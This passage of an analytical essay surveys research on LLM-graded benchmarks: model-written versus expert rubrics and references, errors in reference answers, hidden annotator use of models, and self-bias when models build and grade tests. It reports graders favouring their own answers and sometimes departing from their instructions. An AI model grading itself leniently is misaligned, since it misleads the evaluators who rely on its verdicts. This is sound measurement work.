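| Llama, word choice in the same essays | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama, following instructions | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Separate calls helped a lot on instruction following, where both models tended to answer "yes" to everything when given the questions together. On essays, separate calls were significantly better for Llama on 11 of 13 criteria, while for GPT-4o they were better on six but worse on four. Adding examples and context helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion, though sometimes only slightly, and did little for Llama beyond what separate calls had achieved. These additions had a weaker effect on instruction following. One likely reason is that the examples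 there answered different questions from the answers under review.

Both graders are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. For this question, it matters more that the examples had human scores, which showed the grader how people apply the scale. The examples in SummEval's edited clauses look the same, but they were ones on which models had agreed, so they contain no information about how people score.

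In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adding brief examples to criteria brought a model's grades closer to expert judgement, but having a model expand the criteria made agreement much worse. The benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria that people wrote and reviewed. *ResearchRubrics* compared verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of nine expert annotators on reports from three research agents. It tested bare criteria, criteria with brief examples in brackets, and criteria that a model had expanded with further qualifiers and examples. Agreement was measured by macro F1 on met-or-not-met verdicts.

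| Reports by | Bare criteria | With short examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Adding short examples raised the grader's score by one to three points. Expanding the criteria then lowered it by 19 to 22 points, close to the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the added text shifted the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. For instance, a criterion that asks for "a cited study" can turn into one that asks for a recent, peer-reviewed study with its sample size, and an answer that satisfied the expert will then fail.

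A model can rewrite a rubric without doing this kind of harm. For one of Han and Kim's six versions, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the original text once and was told not to add requirements. Agreement with humans changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The newer model and the ban on additions may each explain part of the contrast with *ResearchRubrics*. But the rewrite did not detectably help either, so a builder who only wants better grades would have little reason to make it.

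### Finding the criteria that need repair

A model that edits a rubric also has to recognise which criteria to leave alone. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) made eight damaged copies of each of 60 expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench. Each copy had one kind of fault, such as subjective wording, duplicate criteria or missing criteria. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 480 damaged copies and the 60 originals, and asked it to name the fault in each rubric or answer "none".

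The model chose correctly among nine options 56.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. But it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so if it were used as an editor, it would try to repair about four in five good rubrics. It also missed all 60 cases in which a criterion required something the grader could not verify.

Some of those alarms may have been justified, since expert rubrics also have faults. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 played all five members of the "expert panel" that decided what was essential, so this finding also compares people with a model. A statistical classifier named the fault in 75% of the damaged rubrics, but it used the differences between each damaged copy and its original, and a builder with a faulty draft has no sound original to compare it with.

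### Rubrics written from scratch

When a model writes the whole rubric, it has to decide what matters as well as how to phrase it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Model graders then chose between the answers in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the annotators' rubric.

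| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |

The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven graders, and two further rounds of refinement by the model did not close it. Gemini 3 Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%, while GPT-4o mini lost a point. Two criteria picked at random from the human rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash to 75.4%.

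One instruction asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year". It gives no interest rate, so the human rubric rewards an answer that asks for one. The model's rubric checks the calculation instead, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and computes a figure, and penalises the one that asks. Rewording the arithmetic criteria would not correct this.

Across five methods, model-written rubrics included 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria "hallucinations". That term is too harsh, because an annotator limited to ten criteria may have left out a good one.

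### How much the choice of pairs enlarges the gap

Zhang and colleagues wanted pairs that would mislead a careless grader. They kept a pair if the instruction was complex, if the worse answer was better formatted, more confident or at least 50% longer, or if model judges had made several reasoning errors about it. The last criterion directly selects pairs that models often misjudge. The effect is visible in the first column of the table, where DeepSeek-v3.2 does worse than chance.

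In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on RubricBench, which contains misleading answer pairs, and on three broader collections of ordinary pairs. Using its own rubrics instead of none raised the model's score on RubricBench from 55.2% to 59.0%, but lowered its average on the broader collections from 87.0% to 78.5%. With human rubrics, it scored 83.1% on RubricBench.

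The broader collections have no human rubrics, so nobody has measured the gap there. It cannot exceed 21.5 points, because no rubric can take the grader above 100%, and that limit is below the same grader's 24.1-point gap on RubricBench. If human rubrics only brought the grader back to the 87.0% it reached on its own, the gap would be 8.5 points. The figure of about 27 points therefore describes hard pairs and probably overstates the loss on typical ones. Hard pairs still matter a lot to benchmark builders, because strong candidate models often produce wrong answers that are long, tidy and confident.

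### Learning criteria from human preferences

The main purpose of *Support Vector Rubrics* (SVR) was to close this gap without having people write rubrics. SVR starts from 36,591 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that separate the preferred answer from the other one. Rubricon's strong–weak edge instead treats the stronger model's answers as better.

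SVR collects the criteria in a bank and learns how much each should count. For a prompt x and answers a and b, its score is

F = Σ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ(x, a, b).

Here zᵢ measures which of the two answers criterion i favours and how strongly, wᵢ is the criterion's general weight, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt. A positive F means answer a wins. Training adjusts the weights so that F agrees with the human preferences as often as possible. SVR then repeats the search for criteria on the pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. For a new prompt, it uses the six criteria with the highest combined weight.

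With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, which cut the gap from 24.1 points to 0.3. With four other graders, the same bank scored 77% to 82%. This is a strong result, but it still depended on tens of thousands of human preferences. These came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections from which RubricBench drew its pairs. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of training examples whose text overlapped with their tests, but the remaining examples may reflect the same people's tastes.

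The wording of the criteria accounts for only part of the gain. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, about five points above GPT-OSS-120B's own rubrics and 19 points below the human ones. SVR and the human rubrics have similar overall accuracy, but on 26.8% of the pairs only one of them is right. SVR did worse on safety questions, at 83.8% against 92.5% for the human rubrics. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, and SVR preferred a list of suggestions to the revised text because it had no criterion for whether the answer did what the user asked.

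Showing a model existing human rubrics can also help. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote rubrics quite unlike the human ones when it saw only the question, but came closer when it also saw human rubrics for similar questions. This suits a benchmark builder who already has expert rubrics for some questions in a field and wants drafts for the rest.

### Detecting bad answers and rewarding better ones

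A model-written rubric may be good enough for one purpose and fail at another. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared physicians' rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions with rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question and then made the smallest changes that would satisfy every criterion in the model-written rubric. If that rubric captured what physicians value, the revised answer should also meet more of their criteria. The measure is

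(physician criteria met after − physician criteria met before) / physician criteria failed before.

If an answer failed four physician criteria, a revision that met one of them without losing any others would score 0.25. Revising answers to satisfy Qwen's rubrics did not improve them on the physicians' criteria, and revising them to satisfy Opus 5's rubrics improved them slightly. When GPT-5.6 Terra instead changed the answers to fail the model-written criteria, scores on the physicians' criteria fell substantially.

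A developer could therefore use these rubrics to detect that a new version of a model has got worse. The rubrics are much less suited to comparing two good models, which is what many benchmarks are for. The fall in scores may also overstate how well they catch faults, because an answer altered to fail a whole checklist has probably become worse in ways that almost any sensible rubric would catch. More familiar measures, such as similarity of wording or correlation of scores, had given all three sets of rubrics middling results and did not show that they were better at catching faults than at rewarding improvement.

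### Which edits need human labels

A few edits are safe without new human verdicts because what the expert meant is already clear from the existing text. One is restoring the missing brackets in the lease reference. Another is rewording a HealthBench criterion that required the grader to fail any response that asked the user for more information. In Han and Kim's trial runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had failed, but then marked the criterion as met. The wording "met if the response asks for no further information" would keep the physicians' requirement and make clear when to mark the criterion as met. Judging criteria in separate calls is also low-risk because it doesn't change their wording, but GPT-4o's results on essays are a reason to test it first.

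An edit needs an expert when it chooses between two reasonable readings, adds or removes a requirement, changes a weight, or supplies an example of a pass or a fail. Splitting a criterion can also need one if it changes how many points each part earns. Graders' disagreements help identify such cases, and the author can often settle a case by answering one question. For the lease criterion, the builder would ask the author whether an answer that names the exemption without giving a reason should pass.

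Testing the new wording doesn't have to take many expert labels either, because a rewording can change agreement with the expert only where it changes a verdict. Suppose the builder grades 200 fresh answers with both wordings, and 20 verdicts differ. An expert can judge those 20 without knowing which wording produced which verdict. If the expert agrees with the new wording on 15 and the old one on five, agreement has risen by 10 verdicts in 200, or five percentage points. If the two wordings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

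## Does the reference output need to be written by a human?

An expert can often settle a disputed criterion in a few minutes, but writing a reference output takes much longer. Krumdick and colleagues report that the analysts who built BFF-Bench needed about an hour to create, tidy and verify each question and its answer. A model can draft an answer in seconds. Whether a benchmark builder can use that draft depends on what the expert's work adds, which researchers have tried to measure in several experiments.

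### Grading with and without a correct reference

Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to the 160 questions in BFF-Bench and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench. Three people judged each answer. Five of the six models then graded the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with one written by a person. The table shows how well the models' verdicts on single answers matched the human ones (Cohen's kappa), counting only questions that the grading model had itself answered wrongly.

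| Grader | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

These figures come from the paper's revision of April 2026.

A grader without a reference has to work out the answer before it can judge another. If it gets the answer wrong, it will tend to fail correct answers and pass those that share its mistake. Writing down its own answer first doesn't help much on these questions, because the mistake is then in the reference. With a correct reference, the grader only has to compare answers, which is easier. With human references, even the small Qwen model agreed with people better over the whole set (0.63) than GPT-4o did without them (0.47).

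On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.52 with its own answer as the reference and 0.59 with a human reference, so the reference mattered much less than on the questions it had failed. With the human reference, kappa was higher on the failed questions, but F1 was almost the same for the two groups (0.84 and 0.86). Kappa depends on how common each label is, which may explain the difference.

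The study's design somewhat favours the human references. The professionals who wrote the BFF-Bench references also graded the answers, with those references in front of them and instructions to treat them as correct. A grader that sees the same reference therefore shares the annotators' standard, including any mistakes in it. Krumdick and colleagues also left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, and models would probably have found those hard to grade too. The estimates for GPT-4o are also imprecise. When the researchers reworded the grader's instructions, its agreement on the failed questions was 0.67 when it had a human reference and 0.10 when it did not. That gap is still very large, and I don't expect the study's design to explain most of it.

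Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found a similar problem in three languages. Without a reference, the graders they tested passed too many wrong answers. Adding a reference changed 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme case, and a comparison with human annotations on a subset showed that the changes were generally correct. They recommend testing a grader on a sample with references before using it without them.

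Most of the models in these experiments are old, and newer ones can answer many more questions. But builders of difficult benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail, and a grader most needs someone else's answer on those tasks.

### What a wrong reference costs

GPT-4 wrote the references that MT-Bench supplied for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 15 had either a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning that led to the right one. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). A sign error in the reference leads to an area of zero and the conclusion that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a grader that relied on the reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

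To separate correctness from authorship, the researchers took the questions that GPT-4o could answer and gave the five graders several kinds of reference.

| Reference | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Written by a person, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

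The difference between the first two rows is small, and their confidence intervals overlap. Some of it may arise because the annotators used the human references when they graded. Wrong references harmed grading far more than irrelevant ones, presumably because a grader can see that an answer to a different question is useless. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it, and that having people verify a model's answers is enough.

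The same figures give a rough idea of how many errors a builder can tolerate. Let a be the agreement with a correct reference, b the agreement with a wrong one and n the agreement with none. If a share q of the references is correct, using them beats having none when

q × a + (1 − q) × b > n, or q > (n − b) / (a − b).

With kappas of 0.61, 0.21 and 0.46, the threshold is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 63%. MT-Bench's references were sound in 25 of 40 cases, also about 63%, so by this estimate they would have been no better than having no reference. This is only an estimate, because kappas do not average exactly and some of MT-Bench's faulty references had the right final answer. The threshold also depends on how well the grader does without a reference. On questions in the same set that the grader itself had got wrong, kappa was 0.24 with a wrong reference and 0.22 with none, so the wrong reference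 did no harm.

Graders do not always follow a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases in which a model recognised that a reference was wrong and, against its instructions, graded the answer correctly. This helps when the reference is wrong, but a grader that relies on its own knowledge can also reject a correct reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that scores become unreliable when the reference conflicts with the grader's own knowledge. Such conflicts are common in specialised benchmarks, because an expert's answer is most valuable where the common belief is mistaken.

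### References from a stronger model

If correctness is what counts, a strong model's answers might be good enough as references for weaker graders. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using 1,385 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. The tasks were mostly everyday instructions, summaries and conversations. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 less capable models did the grading.

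| What the graders received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference, basic instructions | 72.3% |
| No reference, fuller instructions | 73.7% |
| The grader's own answer | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with the same instructions | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with detailed instructions on using it | 79.1% |

Using GPT-4o's answer as the reference instead of the grader's own raised accuracy by less than a point. Accuracy rose much more when the instructions also explained how to use the reference, for example to check facts and to see what a complete answer looks like. Adding a good reference to the prompt without such instructions may therefore help little.

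The average agreement between pairs of graders rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. The rubric experiments showed that graders can agree more with each other without agreeing more with humans, but here accuracy against human choices rose too. On answer pairs where the worse answer had been made superficially attractive, agreement between graders rose by only 2.0 points, while accuracy rose by 7.1.

Shi and colleagues do not report separate results for cases in which GPT-4o's reference was wrong, so their main experiment can't show whether the gain holds in those cases. Their tests with references from weaker models partly answer this. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, accuracy on four of the datasets was 85.6% with GPT-4o's references, 85.0% with those of the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, 83.4% with those of the older Tulu 2 7B, and 83.2% with no references. The weakest model's references therefore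 barely helped a capable grader, but they did not do the harm that Krumdick and colleagues found with wrong references. One likely reason is that most of these tasks have no single right answer. A mediocre summary still shows roughly what a summary should cover, whereas a wrong figure for an accrual doesn't help the grader.

The references also help little when the writer is no better than the grader. GPT-4o reached 87.6% with its own references and 86.8% without any. On the adversarial set of 319 pairs, an expert revised 23 of GPT-4o's references after seeing only the instruction, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more correct verdicts. The researchers had picked those 23 because GPT-4o had misjudged the pairs they belonged to, so its score on them could hardly fall. But three other graders improved by a similar amount.

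An expert who checks a model's drafts must find the wrong ones, and how much work this saves depends on how many there are. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of BFF-Bench correctly, so using its answers as drafts would give the experts 109 references to approve and 51 to correct. If they overlooked one error in five, about ten wrong references would remain, or 6% of the benchmark. The other 94% would be correct, which is well above the 63% threshold, but some of the remaining errors would match the mistakes of the models the benchmark is meant to test.

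### Errors in references by experts

Careful experts also produce wrong references. FrontierMath is a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A program checks the candidate's answer to each problem against a stored one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

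| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

In a note dated 11 May in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. The final share of problems with errors was higher, but it may include less serious errors, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how many errors the models missed.

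Most FrontierMath Tier 4 problems are private, which keeps them out of training data but means few outsiders can check them. Even one of the public problems had a mistake in its statement, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had given the right answer to the problem as written.

A model's disagreement with a stored answer is stronger evidence that the answer is wrong when the model is more capable. Suppose that 20% of the stored answers are wrong and that the model never repeats a wrong one. A model that solves 30% of the problems will disagree with the stored answer on 76% of them, and only about a quarter of those disagreements will be due to a faulty reference. A model that solves 85% will disagree on 32%, and more than three in five of those disagreements will be due to a faulty reference. Claude Fable 5 scores 88% on the corrected Tier 4, according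 to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), so recent models are strong enough to be useful for this check. On tasks that they still mostly fail, a second expert who solves the problem without seeing the first answer remains the better check, though this takes several more hours.

Digital Applied reports that all models' scores rose after the correction, while the ranking stayed broadly the same. This would be expected if the errors were human slips that no model is likely to repeat. Each model loses marks for correct answers to the faulty items, and the best models lose the most. If a fifth of the reference answers were wrong, a model that could solve 80% of the problems would score 64%, and one that could solve 50% would score 40%. Their order would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 30 points to 24.

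HealthBench raises a different doubt about experts as reference writers. Physicians wrote what they considered ideal replies to some of its medical conversations, and OpenAI scored these replies on the benchmark's physician-written rubrics. Physicians who worked without a model scored lower than the leading models. Physicians who could start from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them on average, but those who started from replies by the April 2025 models did not.

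The rubrics reward thoroughness, and few physicians spend their day writing long replies to chat messages, so a low score does not mean that the physicians' medicine was wrong. But if a builder used the unaided replies as references, those references would fail many of the benchmark's own criteria. The result for the newer models is also hard to interpret, because the total score can't distinguish between two explanations. The drafts may have been as good as the physicians could make them, or the physicians may have accepted faults that they would have avoided in their own replies.

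### Whether the writer used a model

Wrong references distort a ranking most when only one candidate repeats their mistakes, as in the earlier example of models A and B. A model that drafted the references is especially likely to repeat those mistakes.

The best remaining argument for human authorship is independence from the candidates. Reviewers can check whether a reference is correct without knowing who wrote it, but they can't tell from the text alone whether it is independent. Independence matters even when the reference has no errors, because a reference based on a model's draft can keep the draft's order of points, level of detail and choice among several sound methods. A grader that looks for resemblance may then give higher scores to candidates that share these features.

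Benchmark builders usually rely on instructions to keep annotators from using language models. BFF-Bench's experts wrote their references from scratch, and when grading answers they could consult any outside source except language-model chatbots. ProfBench banned models from every stage of annotation. Such a ban does not show that everyone complied. Working conditions also matter. BFF-Bench's nine experts were salaried analysts who received no extra pay for the work, so they had less reason to hurry than someone paid per item.

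Evidence from crowd work suggests the risk is real. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model for a summarising task when given no instructions about doing so. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were good but more alike. Professionals with a reputation to protect may behave differently from anonymous crowd workers, but models have improved greatly since 2023, and using one saves much more time on a ten-hour task than on a short summary.

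AI-text detectors are a weak safeguard, especially after a writer has edited the draft, and they can wrongly flag people who write in a plain, regular style. The builder can get more convincing evidence by keeping the writer's drafts and notes and asking the writer to explain some of the choices in a short call. The builder could also have writers complete a sample of tasks under supervision, then compare those references with the ones they wrote alone. If the unsupervised references were much closer to what current models produce, that would be a reason to look further. Similarity is weak evidence of AI use for a calculation with one right answer, but stronger evidence when two long memos use the same headings and optional examples.

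A strict ban on language models may encourage writers to hide their use of them. The benchmark builder gets better information by allowing models for some steps and asking writers to name the model and the step, provided that writers are not penalized for disclosing this. The builder can then check whether a candidate model does unusually well on tasks whose references it helped to write.

### Room for other right answers

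BFF-Bench uses questions that were meant to have unambiguous answers, and a reference is most useful for questions of this kind. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared what a grader needs in order to find errors, both on tasks like these and on tasks without a single clear answer. In a test on 500 pairs, a grader with the reference answer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound answers and on faulty ones) of 0.919. With relevant background knowledge instead, it reached 0.852, and with neither, 0.645. Part of the reference's advantage came from the test's design, because a correct answer simply repeated the reference.

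In a test on 310 summaries, giving the grader a reference summary seemed to make it flag more sentences that contained no error. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out, and a grader may mark the difference as an error. The evidence is weak, since the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods. Still, the study sensibly concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer but can do harm when many other answers would be acceptable.

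References for factual questions can be incomplete too. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looked at 26 answers that were labeled incorrect based on the references but that human annotators judged factually correct. Graders given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Among 624 answers in the development set, reference-based grading was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

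That imbalance suggests that expert time would do the most good on answers that differ from the reference. An answer that matches is rarely wrong, so a builder can usually accept it, but a grader with only the reference can't tell whether a different answer is wrong or a sound alternative. Experts could review a sample of the answers that failed because they differed. Whenever they found a sound one, they could add it to the reference as an accepted alternative, as the author of the lease item might do for $8,030, and regrade the other candidates.

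The grader's instructions affect how far an answer can depart from the reference. Shi and colleagues told their graders to discourage content that went beyond the reference. This is reasonable when a request calls for a brief reply, but in a consulting report it would penalise a candidate for spotting a risk that the expert had missed. Using several references can help, but the gain in their experiment was small. When graders compared the answers with one reference at a time and then voted, accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.3% with five. Language models wrote all five references, and references from five experts might have differed more from one another.

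Legal questions can have many sound answers, and two adequate essays may differ greatly in wording. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives each of its three model graders the case, the reference solution and the candidate's essay, then takes the median score. To see how the graders use the scale, it also has them score three controls for each case: the reference solution itself, the solution to another case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A sensible grader should give the first a high score and the other two low scores.

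These controls would catch a grader that rewards legal-sounding prose, but a grader that rewarded only resemblance to the reference would pass all three controls. A benchmark builder could detect this by adding an essay from a second expert who has not seen the reference. If independent examiners rate the two essays equally and the model graders score the second one 20 points lower, the benchmark is rewarding agreement with the expert who wrote the reference.

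## How grades are biased when models build, answer and grade the same benchmark

A grader that rewards resemblance to one expert's essay is unfair to models that write differently, but the expert has no connection to any of the models being tested. When a model helps set the standard, that model or another from the same family is often being tested too. The benchmark is then circular, because its result depends on the judgement of the models it tests.

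A model's preferences can affect a score through the tasks it generates, the way it words the criteria, the reference output it writes and the verdicts it gives. Having a human write the reference output fully prevents only the third of these.

| The model supplies | How this can favour it as a candidate | What a human-written reference does |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | It picks subjects and phrasing that it handles well | Nothing, since the expert answers whatever the model asked |
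| Criteria | It describes a good answer in terms that fit its own habits | Helps if the expert checks each criterion against the reference |
| Reference output | It repeats its own mistakes and choices when it answers | Closes the route, if the expert worked without the model |
| Verdicts | It overlooks faults in its own answers | Helps where the reference settles what is right |

On the lease question, a grader given the figure of $7,875 can hardly mark its own answer of $10,500 correct. Bias is more likely on the criterion about explaining the exemption, because the grader must decide whether a vague sentence counts as an explanation.

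### Tests that suit their author

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much a model gains on a test it has written. Seven models each generated tests of mathematics and language understanding with BenchMaker, the program described earlier, and then took one another's tests. Because some tests were harder than others, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models on the same test. A model's self-bias is then

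B = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score on a mathematics test is 60%, a model that is exactly average on the human test would get about 66% on its own test.

Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately.

| Cause | What the model contributed | Mathematics | Language |
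|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | Answers to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | Questions, which o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Paraphrases of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

They attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language to wrong answers. These percentages are rough because they are shares of the sum of three effects, which in mathematics is 0.137, well above the measured total of 0.103. OpenAI's o3-mini also replaced human annotators in the second row. Even so, wrong answers are clearly the largest cause of the bias, and correct human references would remove that cause. The tasks would still favour the model that wrote them, but by much less.

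Every question in this experiment had one right answer. The choice of subject and wording could matter more on open-ended tasks, because a task's phrasing can suggest what kind of answer its author would give.

### Adding a biased grader to a biased test

Some benchmark builders have the same model write a test and grade it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of these two roles separately and together, using translations into English from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In the first condition, a model wrote the source texts and an independent translation metric scored the translations. In the second, the model graded translations of human-written texts. In the third, it wrote the texts and graded the translations.

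Bias here is a model's average rank when it does the job itself, minus its average rank when the other two models do it. A value of −0.5 means the model ranks half a place higher when it does the job itself.

| | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Sum of the first two rows | −0.426 | −0.682 | −0.396 |

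Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the texts and the bias from grading compound. All three models showed more bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT showed less than when they only graded, and only Claude's combined bias exceeded the sum of its two separate biases. The grading-only figures come from different texts, so they are only roughly comparable. A builder should expect more bias when one model does both jobs than when a model writes the test and an independent grader scores it, but can't predict how much by adding the two biases.

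When the models did both jobs, each one ranked itself first. At most one can be the best translator, so at least two of the rankings were wrong. This follows without any human grading, which is useful because the study measures true quality only by the other two models' grades.

Much of the effect came from languages that the models write badly. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts broke down into repetition, and Gemini was better than its rivals at turning its own garbled text into clean English. When the models wrote English texts for translation into those languages, bias was at most 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended chat prompts in English and Korean. Bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still placed itself about 0.2 higher in both languages, much the same as in Bemba. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the bias in English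 and Korean as near zero.

Asking a model for a reference can also change the tasks it writes. When Gemini had to supply a translation along with each Bemba text, the error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, apparently because Gemini avoided texts it could not translate well. If an expert later replaced the model's references with better ones, the harder tasks would still be missing.

### Criteria that a model has reworded

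A model that rewords an expert's rubric might describe good work in the terms it would use itself. The closest measurement in these studies is the last row of the *SILENCER* table, where a model gained a small advantage on human questions it had paraphrased. Rewording criteria could have a larger effect, because criteria determine what earns credit, or a smaller one, because candidates usually don't see the rubric and so can't benefit from familiar phrasing when they answer.

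A builder can test this directly. Models A and B, from different companies, each reword the same expert rubrics. An expert, or a grader from a third company, then marks the same answers from A and B under both wordings. With S(A, b) for A's score under B's wording, the advantage is

D = [S(A, a) − S(A, b)] − [S(B, a) − S(B, b)].

Suppose A scores 72 under its own wording and 70 under B's, while B scores 68 under A's wording and 69 under its own. Then D is 2 − (−1), or 3 points, the two models' combined gain from their own wordings. Subtracting the second difference removes any effect that gives both models higher scores under one wording. The grader must be neither A nor B, because a model that graded itself might gain from its own verdicts as well as its own wording.

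### A ratio for self-preference

Graders' verdicts have received much more study than their wording. Pombal and colleagues define self-preference as a ratio of two false positive rates:

ratio = false positive rate on the grader's own answers / average false positive rate on answers by unrelated models.

If a grader wrongly passes 30% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 20% of those that unrelated models' answers fail, its ratio is 1.5. A grader that wrongly passes 60% of the criteria that any model's answers fail, including its own, has a ratio of 1, even though it is a poor grader. The denominator leaves out models from the grader's own family because the grader may favour those too.

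The ratio doesn't show how far a score moves. If a model truly meets a share x of its criteria, self-preference adds about

(own rate − unrelated rate) × (1 − x)

to its score. With rates of 30% and 20%, a model that meets 80% of its criteria gains 2 points and one that meets 40% gains 6. The same bias therefore does more damage on a hard benchmark, where candidates fail most of the criteria.

Pombal and colleagues used 12 models from five families as both graders and candidates on IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. Code determines the correct verdicts for IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and for LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems. Each hidden test in LiveCodeBench counts as a criterion. The table shows the ratios for six of the graders.

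| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 graders had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 failed only 32 of the criteria and wrongly passed itself on seven of them, so its true ratio could be from about 0.5 to 2.5.

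LiveCodeBench gives clearer evidence that a sound standard doesn't remove self-preference. Each criterion was a test that a program either passes or fails, yet most graders still favoured their own answers. On IFEval, the bias was considerably worse in pairwise comparisons than in criterion-by-criterion grading, perhaps because a grader can recognise its own answer more easily when another is beside it.

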